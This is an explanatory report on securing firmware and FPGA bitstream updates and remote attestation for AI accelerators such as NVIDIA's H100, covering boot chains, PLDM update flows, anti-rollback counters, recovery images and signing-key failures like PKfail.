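# Secure remote update and attestation of AI accelerator firmware and reconfigurable logic

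## The programmable parts of an AI accelerator and who might attack them

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of training and running neural networks, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). It also contains several small control processors that run firmware, which is software below the level of the operating system that starts the chip and manages its memory and cryptographic keys. Some accelerators are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose digital circuits are defined by a file called the bitstream. An engineer can replace this file years after the chip has left the factory. Operators send new firmware and bitstreams over a network, often to thousands of machines at a time, because otherwise a technician would have to visit every rack.

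Anyone who can install their own change to an accelerator's firmware or reconfigurable logic gains control beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software cannot inspect it. Secure update is meant to prevent this by having the device check who authorised a change before accepting it. A company about to load its model onto rented GPUs has a different problem, because it cannot directly see what those GPUs are running. Remote attestation addresses this by having the device send signed measurements of its state to a remote verifier, which compares them with the values that approved firmware should produce.

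### From the chip outwards

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, is a well-documented example, though much of the documentation comes from outsiders. The first code it runs is the boot ROM, a small program fixed in the silicon at the factory. Not even NVIDIA can alter it later, so it can serve as the root of trust, the code that every later check assumes is correct. On Hopper and its successor Blackwell, the ROM starts a dedicated security processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the server's main processor, and has finished starting up by the time the operating system's driver loads.

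The next layer, the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory attached to the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS*, which uses the older Ampere generation as its example, describes it as a series of images laid end to end. Firmware on the chip reads these images to start the other small processors before any driver loads. The documentation calls this storage "the ROM", but an administrator can rewrite it. Administrators flash the VBIOS as routine maintenance, and an attacker can misuse the same process.

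Much of the GPU's working firmware is stored on the host. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the H100's security design by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip. They describe how the host's driver sends the GPU the firmware for its GPU System Processor (GSP), the microcontroller that handles initialisation and resource management, and how the FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on that firmware before it runs. NVIDIA typically ships this firmware in the driver package, so an administrator who upgrades the driver also changes the GPU's firmware, perhaps without realising it.

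Two GPUs with identical firmware can behave quite differently if their settings differ. Software can use the FSP to change settings that the Linux kernel documentation calls "knobs". These include error-correcting memory and confidential computing, a mode that isolates a workload in protected memory so that the machine's operator should be unable to read it. Each knob has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value that applies from the next boot.

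Similarly, a security processor on AMD's GPUs validates and loads firmware for the chip's other blocks. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dGPU firmware flashing*, an administrator updates Navi 3x and later GPUs by writing the new image to a special file on the host, then reading that file to start the update.

Eight GPUs usually share one board. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes NVIDIA's version for the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared hardware designs. Besides the GPUs, the board carries four NVSwitch chips that connect them at high speed, an FPGA, and a separate management controller called the HMC. The FPGA has its own management link over PCIe, the standard bus between a server's processor and its cards, and the HMC has one over USB.

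The rest of the server around that board includes the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that can manage the machine remotely and rewrite its firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, gives firmware versions for 21 parts of a single server, six of them on the GPU tray. These parts include the BMC, network cards, storage drives and power supplies. They also include several CPLDs, which are programmable chips similar to FPGAs but smaller that handle control logic on a circuit board, and "external roots of trust", which are separate security chips that check and measure another part's firmware. Updating from one monthly release to the next takes about 1 hour 49 minutes for the motherboard tray if the parts are updated one after another, or 35 minutes in parallel, plus 11 minutes for the GPU tray. For a full GB200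 or GB300 rack, NVIDIA also issues firmware images for the switch trays and power shelves.

| Part | Where its code or setting sits | Who can replace it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boot ROM and fused identity key | The silicon itself | Nobody |
| VBIOS | Flash memory attached to the GPU | The operator, through the BMC or from the host |
| GSP firmware | The driver package on the host | Whoever administers the host's operating system |
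| GPU settings, such as confidential computing | Permanent storage on the GPU | Whoever controls the host or the BMC |
| BMC, HMC, board FPGA, CPLDs | Storage on the boards | The operator, through the BMC or from the host |
| NVSwitch in a rack's switch tray | Storage on the tray | The switch's administrator |
| Logic of an FPGA accelerator | Volatile memory inside the FPGA | The host; in a cloud, the tenant, within a region the provider sets aside |

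The maker writes and signs nearly all of this firmware, and the operator decides when to install it. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, updating a DGX H100 requires only the update tool or knowledge of the programming interface, the firmware package, and the BMC's network address, user name and password. The sample commands use `admin` for both the user name and password. New firmware does not always run immediately. To activate it, the operator restarts the BMC with a command, power-cycles the whole system for the GPU tray, and cuts mains power for the external roots of trust and CPLDs, either by hand or through a remotely controlled power unit. Until then, a server can hold one version in storage and run another.

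### How an FPGA works

An FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks joined by wiring that a designer can connect in almost any pattern. The basic element is the lookup table, a tiny memory. *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* gives the example of a table with two inputs and four stored bits, in which the inputs select the bit to output. Storing 0, 0, 0, 1 for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 makes the table an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and storing 0, 1, 1, 1 makes the same hardware an OR gate. A table with *n* inputs holds 2ⁿ bits and can encode any Boolean function of those inputs. A flip-flop beside the table keeps a result from one clock tick to the next, and further configuration bits set which wires join which blocks. Large FPGAs contain millions of these elements.

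Modern FPGAs also include fixed-function blocks. The survey *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) lists multiply-accumulate units, which perform most of a neural network's computation, and on-chip memory, which keeps the network's weights close to those units.

The bitstream is the complete list of these settings. *ARIANNA* (2025), a paper on hiding parts of a chip design inside reconfigurable logic, uses small embedded FPGAs in which each bit controls some piece of the fabric and the file loads one bit per clock cycle. Other designs load it in larger frames. FPGAs generally keep the configuration in static RAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip has to load the bitstream again from a flash chip or the host at every power-up. Each load gives an attacker a chance to copy or alter the file.

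In AI systems, FPGAs sometimes do the main computation. *A Visionary Look at the Security of Reconfigurable Cloud Computing* (Stojilović, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) traces this use to Microsoft, which put FPGAs in its servers to speed up Bing search and later used them for neural-network inference. Amazon, Alibaba and others rent FPGAs to customers. The provider controls a fixed part of the configuration, called the shell, which contains the PCIe interface, the memory controller and the logic that loads configuration images. The customer's logic goes in the rest of the chip. On Amazon's FPGA servers, the shell takes up about a fifth of the chip. On AMD's Alveo accelerator cards, the host programs the FPGA over PCIe, while a separate controller on the card communicates with the server's BMC.

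FPGAs are also used, less conspicuously, on GPU and server boards. The FPGA on NVIDIA's eight-GPU board reads two pins that set how many separate PCIe clock and reset signals serve the GPUs and switches. Supermicro's G1SMH-G, a server board for NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip, carries an Intel Cyclone 10 GX FPGA. A data centre that has never bought an FPGA accelerator may still own thousands of FPGAs, each with an updatable bitstream.

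### Hashes, keys and nonces

Protecting all these parts relies on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 48 bytes for SHA-384. Changing one bit of a firmware image changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. In attestation, a measurement is a recorded hash of firmware, logic or settings.

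A hash cannot show who produced the file, since an attacker can replace the file and its hash together. A message authentication code solves this problem by including a secret key in the calculation. On the H100, software in the customer's protected virtual machine can attach such a code to a command for the GPU. A security engine on the GPU called SEC2 recomputes the code with the same key before it executes the command. An attacker on the bus between them cannot forge a code without the key. Because both ends hold the same key, the code cannot prove which of them made it.

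Digital signatures don't need a shared secret. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA signs the first stage of the GSP's firmware with a 3,072-bit RSA key, and every Hopper GPU can check that signature without storing anything that would help a thief sign new firmware.

A verifier can rely on the check only if it knows whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given party, and a certificate chain links such statements up to a root that the verifier already accepts. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates for the H100. The lowest is for the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. The next three are for the individual device, the authority that provisioned it, and the model, and the last is NVIDIA's root. The verifier discards the root certificate that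 the driver supplies and uses its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise substitute a false one.

A nonce is a random number used once. In NVIDIA's GB200 rack switches, a caller requesting measurements can send a 256-bit nonce, which the security chip signs together with the measurements. Replaying an old report fails because it contains an old nonce. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes one interface where the nonce is optional and the BMC generates it if the caller leaves it out. A caller who suspects the BMC should always supply the nonce.

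### Refusing bad code and recording what ran

Devices use these tools at start-up for two purposes. With secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. With measured boot, each stage hashes the next, stores the hash where later code cannot rewrite it undetected, and runs the next stage whatever the hash is. Someone else can then use the stored hashes to judge the code that ran.

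Secure boot and measured boot treat genuine but outdated firmware differently. If an operator installs a two-year-old version with a known vulnerability, NVIDIA's signature on it is still valid, so secure boot accepts it unless the device has an anti-rollback mechanism. Measured boot lets the old version run too, but a verifier who knows the current reference value will see the mismatch and can withhold data from the machine. Signature checks also don't detect insecure settings, because a GPU with confidential computing switched off still runs genuine firmware.

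Most modern servers combine the two. The H100 rejects unsigned GSP firmware and also reports up to 64 measurements. In the GB200 switch tray, external roots of trust separately measure the BMC image, the FPGA bitstream, the processor's start-up firmware and the NVSwitch firmware. A Trusted Platform Module, a standard security chip, records the operating system's bootloaders and part of the start-up configuration.

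### Five attackers

A remote tenant rents computing time and has no physical access to the hardware. On a bare-metal server, which has no virtualisation layer, the tenant administers the operating system, can try the update tools from there, and might leave altered firmware behind for the next customer. NVIDIA publishes the NCX Infra Controller, software for cloud operators whose first stated principle is that the machine is untrustworthy. It blocks the tenant's host from reaching the BMC and has the operator's own systems check and update firmware. This separation depends on the BMC's own login being secure, and Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC software package, that let attackers bypass authentication remotely.

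Customers who rent FPGAs can also attack through the circuits they design. Stojilović and colleagues review attacks in which a customer's logic draws so much current that the shared supply voltage dips, causing errors in another customer's computation or crashing the device. Other circuits detect tiny delays caused by the other customer's power use, from which an attacker can recover secrets, including the images that a neural network was classifying. These attacks mostly depend on two customers using one FPGA at the same time, so a provider that gives each customer a whole chip avoids many of them.

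A malicious operator, or an intruder with the operator's credentials, starts from a much stronger position. In their threat model for NVIDIA's confidential computing, Gu and colleagues assume this attacker controls the host's operating system and boot firmware, and may also tamper with PCIe traffic, flash the VBIOS, reach the GPU through the BMC, or pull it out of the machine. To test how much of the GPU remained visible from the host, they read all 16 megabytes of its control-register space. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, so the importance of this exposure is unknown. *CVE-2024-0114 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a more direct route, a flaw through which an administrator of the BMC could become administrator of the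 HMC on the Hopper board and possibly run code there.

A supply-chain intruder alters a device or its software before the buyer receives it. One DGX B300 offers many opportunities because it contains firmware-bearing parts from Broadcom, Intel, Micron and Delta as well as NVIDIA. The flaws Eclypsium reported in AMI's software in December 2022 included default credentials that gave full control of the BMC. As far as anyone has shown, those flaws were mistakes, but a deliberate fault in a shared component would reach just as many server brands.

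An owner with the device on a bench has unlimited time to desolder the flash chip and rewrite it, attach probes to the wires, or disturb the supply voltage at the moment of a signature check. NVIDIA's threat model excludes the most elaborate physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, and Gu and colleagues consider them difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A cloud customer can reasonably accept that exclusion, but it is harder to accept when the firmware is meant to restrict the owner, because an owner with a hundred GPUs can sacrifice several while learning how to open the rest.

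The last potential attacker is the vendor itself, or a state that compels it. Whoever holds the signing key can produce firmware that passes every check described above. Attestation gives limited protection. On the H100, NVIDIA's service supplies the reference values under NVIDIA's certificates, so a malicious update can come with a matching reference value. To detect this, an outsider would need an independent record of which versions exist, or a way to inspect their code.

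### Four goals

Authenticity means that only authorised code runs and that a report comes from the device it names. All five attackers threaten it, but when the attacker is the vendor, the problem is the authorisation itself.

Freshness means that the firmware is not an obsolete version and that the attestation report describes the device's current state. The operator is the main threat to both because it chooses which image to install and carries the messages between device and verifier. An owner with physical access to the device can do the same and can also restore an old copy of the flash memory. A tenant threatens freshness only on machines that let the host access the update path.

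Confidentiality covers the customer's data, the device's private keys and, for an FPGA, the design in the bitstream. A neighbouring tenant may get at data through the shared power supply, and an operator can monitor the bus. An owner who probes the hardware would most likely target the keys and bitstream. A vendor or an intruder in the supply chain could more simply supply firmware that copies the secrets out.

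Recoverability means that a device can return to a working state after a failed or hostile update. NVIDIA documents a scheme for its BlueField network cards in which the BMC holds "golden images", clean copies that an administrator can reinstall. A tenant who corrupts firmware threatens recoverability, as does a supply-chain intruder who tampers with the golden images before they are needed, and a vendor's faulty release can disable a whole fleet. Smaller bugs can also hinder recovery. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) reports flaws in the management controller of servers with AMD's MI300X accelerator that let an attacker with privileges delete files or crash the service that would carry out repairs. No such protection is possible against the operator, who can always switch the machine off, so NVIDIA's confidential computing does not guarantee availability.

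## How a firmware update is checked, installed and undone

Suppose NVIDIA fixes a fault in the H100's VBIOS and an operator wants to install the fix on a server with eight of these GPUs. The new file travels from NVIDIA's build machines through a download site, the operator's network and the server's BMC to the GPUs' flash chips. An attacker might control any of the systems in between. The update can still be safe if each GPU checks NVIDIA's signature itself and nobody has stolen the signing key.

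*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft for comment from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into protection (keeping unauthorised changes out), detection (noticing any that get in) and recovery (restoring a good copy). NIST released the guideline in 2018 as Special Publication 800-193. The draft covers GPUs by name. It calls an update authentic if its source and contents check out against the maker's signature, and authorised if someone entitled to order it, normally the device's owner, did so. The maker and owner of a data-centre GPU are usually different companies.

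### Image, manifest and package

The vendor's build produces an image, the bytes that the device will execute, which is accompanied by a manifest. Arm's programming interface for firmware updates defines a manifest as signed metadata about the image, either bundled into the same file or kept separately. A manifest typically gives the image's version, hash and intended hardware, and the signature has to cover these details as well as the code. If the version number were not signed, an attacker could relabel a genuine old image as new, and the signature on the code would still be valid.

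Vendors then wrap one or more images in a package. *PLDM for Firmware Update Specification*, from the server-management industry body DMTF, defines a common package format and the messages used to install the package (PLDM stands for Platform Level Data Model). Device makers used to supply their own update tools, which normally ran inside the host's operating system. With PLDM, a BMC can update many makers' devices in the same way without involving the host.

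The package header lists the types of device the update is for, by identifiers such as PCI vendor and device numbers. It also gives each image's classification, size, version and position in the file, followed by a checksum. The checksum catches only accidental damage, so security depends on the signatures inside. CHIPS Alliance's *PLDM Update Package* describes the package for Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust built into a chip. The first component is Caliptra's own firmware, the second is a manifest covering the remaining images, and those images follow.

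### From the BMC to the flash chip

An operator delivers a package through the BMC using Redfish, a DMTF standard for managing servers through web requests. In NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX H100 and H200, the operator gives the update tool, `nvfwupd`, a small file naming the target. For the GPU tray, the target is a single Redfish address, and one command updates the VBIOS, NVSwitch chips, external roots of trust and board FPGA in parallel. The tray's own management controller also has a Redfish interface, which the server's controller uses to manage the tray, according to DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases*. On Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems, NVIDIA supports updating the GPU and FPGA with `nvfwupd` only through the BMC.

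PLDM calls the controller that sends the images the update agent. The exchange with each device goes like this:

1. The agent sends a request to update. If the device is available, it enters update mode and accepts no other update until this one ends.
2. The agent sends a table of the components on offer, with their versions.
3. The agent names one component, and the device fetches the image in pieces, requesting each by its offset and length.
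4. The device verifies the complete image and reports the result.
5. The device writes the image to permanent storage, a step that DMTF calls "apply".
6. When every component has reached this point, the agent sends a command to activate the new firmware.

If the agent disappears halfway, a timer in the device ends update mode. A device that has already started writing finishes the write first.

DMTF leaves the method of verifying the image in step 4 to "FD-specific methods" (FD is the firmware device). A device that checked only a checksum could therefore complete the whole exchange correctly, so a product's claim of PLDM support is little evidence of security. Regenscheid, by contrast, requires the vendor to sign the image with an approved algorithm of at least 112-bit strength, and the device to verify the signature before the update to permanent storage is complete.

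The device needs somewhere to keep the image while verifying it. Regenscheid gives two safe arrangements. The device can hold the image in RAM, verify it there and then write it to flash, or it can write the image to a spare region of flash, verify it there and then make that region active. PLDM also allows "auto-apply", in which a device with no temporary storage writes each piece straight to its final location as it arrives. This is harmless if that location is a spare region, but a device with only one region will already have overwritten its old firmware by the time the signature check fails.

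Some devices switch to the new image as soon as they receive the activation command, while others wait for a reset, reboot or power cycle. According to NVIDIA (2025), its BlueField network cards ignore ordinary warm reboots after a PLDM update until an administrator sets a reset trigger, so the administrator can choose when the card goes offline. After the DGX restarts, the operator runs the version command again and compares the installed versions with the package. The command gets these versions through the BMC, so an operator who doesn't trust the BMC needs signed measurements from the devices instead.

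### Firmware that the GPU receives at every start

The VBIOS is written to flash this way, but much of the H100's other firmware is not, because the host's driver supplies it each time it starts the GPU.

An NVIDIA forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, gives the rough boot order as the root of trust outside the chip, if the board has one, then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. Gu and colleagues identify the external root of trust as a Microchip controller, the CEC1736. Both this controller and the FSP's boot ROM authenticate the FSP's firmware before the FSP finishes booting, so a flaw in one check should not be enough to let malicious code through.

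Once the FSP is running, the driver unpacks a first-stage loader, the GSP-FMC, and the GSP's main firmware, the GSP-RM, from its own package. It puts both in system memory that has no special protection and sends the FSP a message containing the loader's address, hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and lets it run. The loader then sets aside part of the GPU's memory, copies the main firmware there, verifies it and starts the GSP. SEC2 comes last, but Gu and colleagues could not observe that handover because it takes place inside the chip.

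The driver sends the public key along with the signature, so the device needs a way to reject a forger's key. In the usual solution, which Regenscheid describes, the device stores a hash of the legitimate key, hashes whatever key it receives and continues only if the two hashes match. The FSP presumably does something similar.

At startup, NVIDIA's Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs use SEC2 to load a separate "booter" program instead of relying on the FSP, according to a 2026 Linux kernel patch by NVIDIA engineer John Hubbard. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that Blackwell can also start the GSP through SEC2, so an auditor should not assume that the Hopper sequence applies to later chips.

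After a driver upgrade, the GPU receives the new GSP firmware the next time the driver starts it. The upgrade doesn't write to the card's flash chip, so a bad release might stop the GPU from working but cannot leave the flash half-written. An administrator can undo the change by reinstalling the old driver. Updating the VBIOS can be more awkward. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, users who wanted confidential computing had VBIOS version 96.00.30.00.01, while NVIDIA's guide required at least 96.00.68.00.00. One of them eventually got the new version from the company that had sold the server.

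According to an answer in another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU measures firmware from both sources but not the driver that delivers the firmware. The person who asked had loaded a modified driver and found that the comparison with NVIDIA's reference values still passed.

Loading firmware from the host also makes it easier to go back to an old version. Anyone who administers the host can offer the GPU an old GSP image with a valid signature, and only a version check on the GPU would prevent it from loading. The sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed has a signature check at each handover but no version comparison, although the chip may compare versions internally, where they could not see it.

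### Why a check at write time is not enough

If a device checks the signature only when it writes a new image to flash, anyone who can change the flash afterwards can install unsigned firmware. An owner could desolder the flash chip and rewrite it directly, and a remote attacker could exploit a bug that lets software write to flash without going through the update code. In many devices, the running firmware checks the signature on its replacement, so an attacker who has compromised that firmware can approve any image.

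When the device checks at every boot, the boot ROM verifies whatever image is in flash, however it got there. Regenscheid asks for checks at both update and boot. The device should allow changes to flash only through the authenticated update process, and something that survives an attack on the main firmware should verify that firmware before it runs. The draft exempts FPGAs and CPLDs that cannot verify their configuration cryptographically, requiring only hardware that detects a failed load. Such hardware would catch a damaged bitstream, but probably not a well-formed malicious one.

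A server that checks its firmware only at boot can run for six months without checking it again. Regenscheid permits further checks while the device is running but does not require them.

A device can also check one copy of an image and run another. Suppose a security processor reads an image from the host's memory, finds the signature valid, and then reads the same memory again to load the code. A malicious host can leave the genuine image in place for the first read and replace it before the second, so the device runs code it never checked. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

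To stop an attacker from altering the image after it is checked, the device should first copy it to memory that the attacker cannot change, then verify that copy and run it. Hopper GPUs copy before verifying, first for the loader and then for the main firmware. This order matters because both images start in memory that a hostile host can alter. Ampere GPUs also have protected memory for sensitive material, a region that signed code from the VBIOS sets aside and only the most privileged microcode can access, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

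NVIDIA cannot sign some of the data the GPU reads, because the driver calculates it during start-up. The driver works out how much memory the GSP's firmware needs and writes the sizes into a small data structure, which the loader reads before it sets aside the memory. If the loader accepted an absurd size, it might write outside the intended region, even though every image was genuine. Regenscheid's rule for such data is to treat everything that arrives from software on the host as untrusted.

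### Refusing old versions

An outdated firmware image keeps its valid signature, and attackers exploit that by downgrading devices to it. MITRE's *TID-216*, an entry in a public catalogue of device threats, cites attacks on Cisco equipment in which the hacking group BlackTech used firmware downgrades.

Devices use a security version, a number in the signed part of the image, to defend against rollback to unsafe firmware. It is separate from the release number, and the vendor raises it only when earlier images have become too dangerous to run. The device keeps a matching counter in eFuses, which it can burn but never restore, and accepts an image only if the image's security version is at least as high as the counter. The number of fuses limits how high the counter can go, so vendors have another reason not to raise the version with every release.

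Take a device whose counter stands at 3. Someone offers it three images, all with valid signatures.

| Security version of the image | Comparison | What the device does | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 is below 3 | Refuses it | 3 |
| 3 | 3 equals 3 | Runs it | 3 |
| 4 | 4 is above 3 | Runs it | 4, once the device burns another fuse |

The operator can still switch between releases that carry security version 3, which is useful if the newer one is slow or unstable. After the counter reaches 4, the device rejects all version 3 releases.

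PLDM packages can also include a comparison stamp, a number that helps the BMC tell which image is newer. The stamp sits in a header protected only by a checksum, so the device should rely on the version inside the signed image.

The device also has to burn the fuse at the right moment. Suppose it has two storage slots, with version 4 newly written to slot A and the old version 3 still in slot B. It verifies version 4, raises the counter to 4 and starts the new code, which crashes after ten seconds because it is incompatible with this board. The device restarts, crashes again and falls back to slot B. The image there worked before the update, but its security version is now below the counter, so the boot ROM refuses it. The device is left without usable firmware, and the operator cannot restore the fuse.

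If the device had started version 4 with the counter still at 3, it could have fallen back to slot B after the crash and kept working. It would have burned the fuse only after version 4 had run successfully and a copy was in slot B.

MITRE's *MID-030* compares two ways of timing the counter increase. With an automatic update on reset, the boot ROM raises the counter as soon as a newer image passes the secure boot checks. This leaves an attacker no time to restore the old version, but the checks establish only that the image is genuine, and it may still be faulty. If it is, the vendor can recover the device by repackaging the old code under a higher version number, provided the operator can still load it.

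With an update on command, a management service sends the device a secure message once the service has found no faults in the new version. Until the device receives it, both the operator and an attacker can return the device to the old version. Blocking the message may also stop a device that waits for it before starting normal work. For a data centre that trusts its own administrators, a few hours of exposure seems acceptable in return for being able to undo a bad release. The method is poorly suited to cases where the owner is the suspected attacker, because the owner can block the message indefinitely and keep the old version available.

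An attacker who can raise the counter at will has an easier option, which is to set it above the version number of every existing image so that the device cannot start. MITRE considers the risks serious enough that designers should ask whether rollback protection suits their product at all. Regenscheid requires devices to be able to block unauthorised downgrades, but accepts that operators sometimes need to reverse a faulty update. One suggestion in the draft is to allow a downgrade only when someone is physically present at the machine, which would be safe but slow in a building with ten thousand GPUs.

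### Failed updates and recovery images

An interrupted update can disable a device because the code that would accept a repaired image is often stored in the same flash being rewritten. NVIDIA tells DGX operators to stop all GPU activity before updating, including its own monitoring command `nvidia-smi`, and warns that a heavy workload can disrupt the update and leave a component unusable. DMTF strongly recommends against cancelling a PLDM update partway, since a device with only some of its new components may not work normally. DMTF does not define a recovery procedure, so each manufacturer has to design one.

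Many failed updates do no damage. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* describes one that happens when the server is off. The GPU board is then missing from the BMC's inventory, so the update stops at the inventory check before writing anything.

Keeping two copies of the firmware protects against interrupted writes. *PLDM IFWI Update*, from Xilinx (now owned by AMD), describes how this works on AMD's MA35D accelerator card. The BMC first sends the new components to a staging area in the flash of the card's controller. After verification, the new firmware goes into partition A, while partition B still holds the old version. The card copies A to B only after the new firmware has booted successfully. If the power fails at any point, at least one complete image remains.

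Both partitions then contain the same version. The backup can restore a card whose primary copy becomes corrupted, but it no longer helps with a software fault that appears a week later, because partition B has the same fault. The operator would have to download and reinstall the previous release, if the anti-rollback counter still allows it.

NVIDIA calls its equivalent step a background copy. For the DGX's BMC and system BIOS, the operator starts it by hand with the Redfish command `CommitImage`, after restarting the machine and confirming the new versions, so an operator who doubts the release can postpone the copy. For the GPU tray, NVIDIA tells operators to wait for the background copy to finish before restarting, so the backup there may contain the new firmware before any GPU has run it.

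A recovery image is an extra copy of the firmware that the device doesn't use in normal operation. Regenscheid advises protecting it separately from the running firmware, so that an attacker who corrupts one doesn't automatically gain access to the other. A device too simple to repair itself can rely on another part of the server for repair, such as the BMC, if the two communicate over a secure channel. The device can store the image locally, so that recovery works without a network, or fetch it from a remote server, which makes it easier to supply a recent version.

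Local recovery images go out of date. If the attacker got in through a hole in version 3 and the recovery image is also version 3, recovery restores the same hole and the attacker can return. Regenscheid warns about this cycle of attack and recovery. If the counter has since moved to 4, the device may refuse the recovery image, so the maker needs to replace that image before raising the counter. Automatic recovery can also destroy evidence by writing over the altered firmware, so some administrators prefer the device to stop until they have saved a copy for investigation.

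Restoring the old firmware does not restore the old settings. New firmware may change the format of stored configuration data, and the previous version might then misread it. Regenscheid expects updated firmware to accept the existing data, convert it or reset it to defaults. NVIDIA's instructions for the DGX H100 require a factory reset when an operator updates directly from release 1.0.0 or 1.1.1 to 24.09.1, skipping the intermediate release 1.1.3.

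## Signing keys and what happens when the signature check fails

Most of an update's protections depend on the signature check. An attacker who steals the private key, or makes the check accept a forgery, can also choose the signed version number and so get past the anti-rollback counter.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the code is safe or that the signer knew what was in it. In the ShadowHammer attack, intruders altered the ASUS Live Update Utility, which delivers start-up firmware and other software to ASUS computers. According to Eclypsium's *Weak Links Firmware Security for ICT Supply Chains* (2022), more than 57,000 users received malicious updates with valid signatures, so checking the signature would not have protected them.

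Signed firmware can also contain honest mistakes. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a flawed start-up module that Microsoft signed with a key many PCs accept by default. The module reads a memory address from a stored setting and writes to that address without checking it. An attacker with enough privileges can install this genuine module on a machine that never had it, change the setting, and run unsigned code during start-up.

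### Keeping the private key

A careful vendor keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates the key internally and signs files on request without releasing the key. An intruder on the vendor's build server might still get the HSM to sign a malicious image, but cannot copy the key and keep signing after losing access. The vendor therefore also has to control who can request a signature and log each request.

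Developers need to sign experimental builds many times a day, so vendors give them a separate test key with looser protection. This is safe only if customers' devices reject the test key.

The Platform Key is the top key of Secure Boot on PCs and servers, and whoever holds its private half can change the lists of what the machine may run at start-up. AMI, whose start-up firmware many computer makers use, supplied a test Platform Key and expected each maker to replace it. Many never did, although the certificate's name included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and the resulting problem is known as PKfail. *PKfail*, by the firmware security company Binarly, reports finding the private half of one such key on GitHub, in an encrypted file with a four-character password. Binarly then scanned tens of thousands of firmware images and found untrusted Platform Keys in more than 10% of them. The affected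 images dated from May 2012 to June 2024, and Binarly listed almost 900 affected devices.

This happened partly because nothing in the firmware acted on the warning. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the start-up firmware checks a key only against its local database and ignores the certificate's own details. AMI told the Center that it provides test keys for development, not production. Phoenix, a competitor, said that every independent firmware vendor had at some point had a customer who didn't replace the test keys. A maker could catch this with an automated check that blocks the release of any image containing a known test key. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device among those released that year.

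PKfail concerned the main processor's start-up firmware, so it is an analogy for GPU firmware, although Fujitsu and Supermicro both confirmed that their products were affected, and these may have included some GPU hosts. Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) reports a case closer to accelerators, in which a Supermicro test key, also marked "DO NOT TRUST", was found in BMC firmware for boards including the G1SMH-G, the Grace Hopper board with an FPGA. The BMC's bootloader tries several public keys and accepts an image if any one of them verifies the signature, so the check is only as secure as the weakest key. The test key's certificate is valid for almost 50 years, compared with 15 for the production key's. Binarly thinks the production key came from an HSM and the test key probably did not.

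Supermicro denied this was a vulnerability. It said the production key must verify the whole image before the test key can verify any part, and that it guards the test key strictly. Binarly could not confirm the first claim without reading the BMC chip's internal memory, and agreed that nobody had leaked the test key's private half. The risk therefore depends on the private key leaking in future or on someone working it out, as outsiders did with an NVIDIA debug key.

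### Taking a key out of service

After a theft, the vendor has to make devices stop accepting the stolen key, and an expiry date is not enough to do that. In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked data that included two certificates for signing Windows software, which had expired in 2014 and 2018. NVIDIA (2022) advised customers not to trust any certificate past its expiry date, but Windows did not follow that rule for drivers. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported that criminals were already using the stolen certificates. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected the problem to last until Microsoft put the certificates on its revocation list.

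The stolen certificates were for signing Windows drivers and programs. Nobody has shown that Lapsus$ obtained the keys for GPU firmware, so the theft is only an analogy here, even though the victim makes accelerators. Certificate expiry is an even weaker protection on a GPU, which typically has no trustworthy clock when it powers up and so cannot check whether a date has passed.

Chips can instead revoke keys with eFuses. Suppose a chip holds the hashes of four public keys, with one revocation fuse for each. If a thief takes key 1, the vendor signs a new release with key 2, and the device burns the fuse for key 1 after the new release has run successfully. From then on the boot ROM rejects everything signed with key 1, including the vendor's good releases, so the vendor must replace old recovery images first, as it must before raising the anti-rollback counter. Devices that are switched off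 or slow to update remain exposed. If the thief's firmware reaches a device before the new release does, it can leave the fuse unburned.

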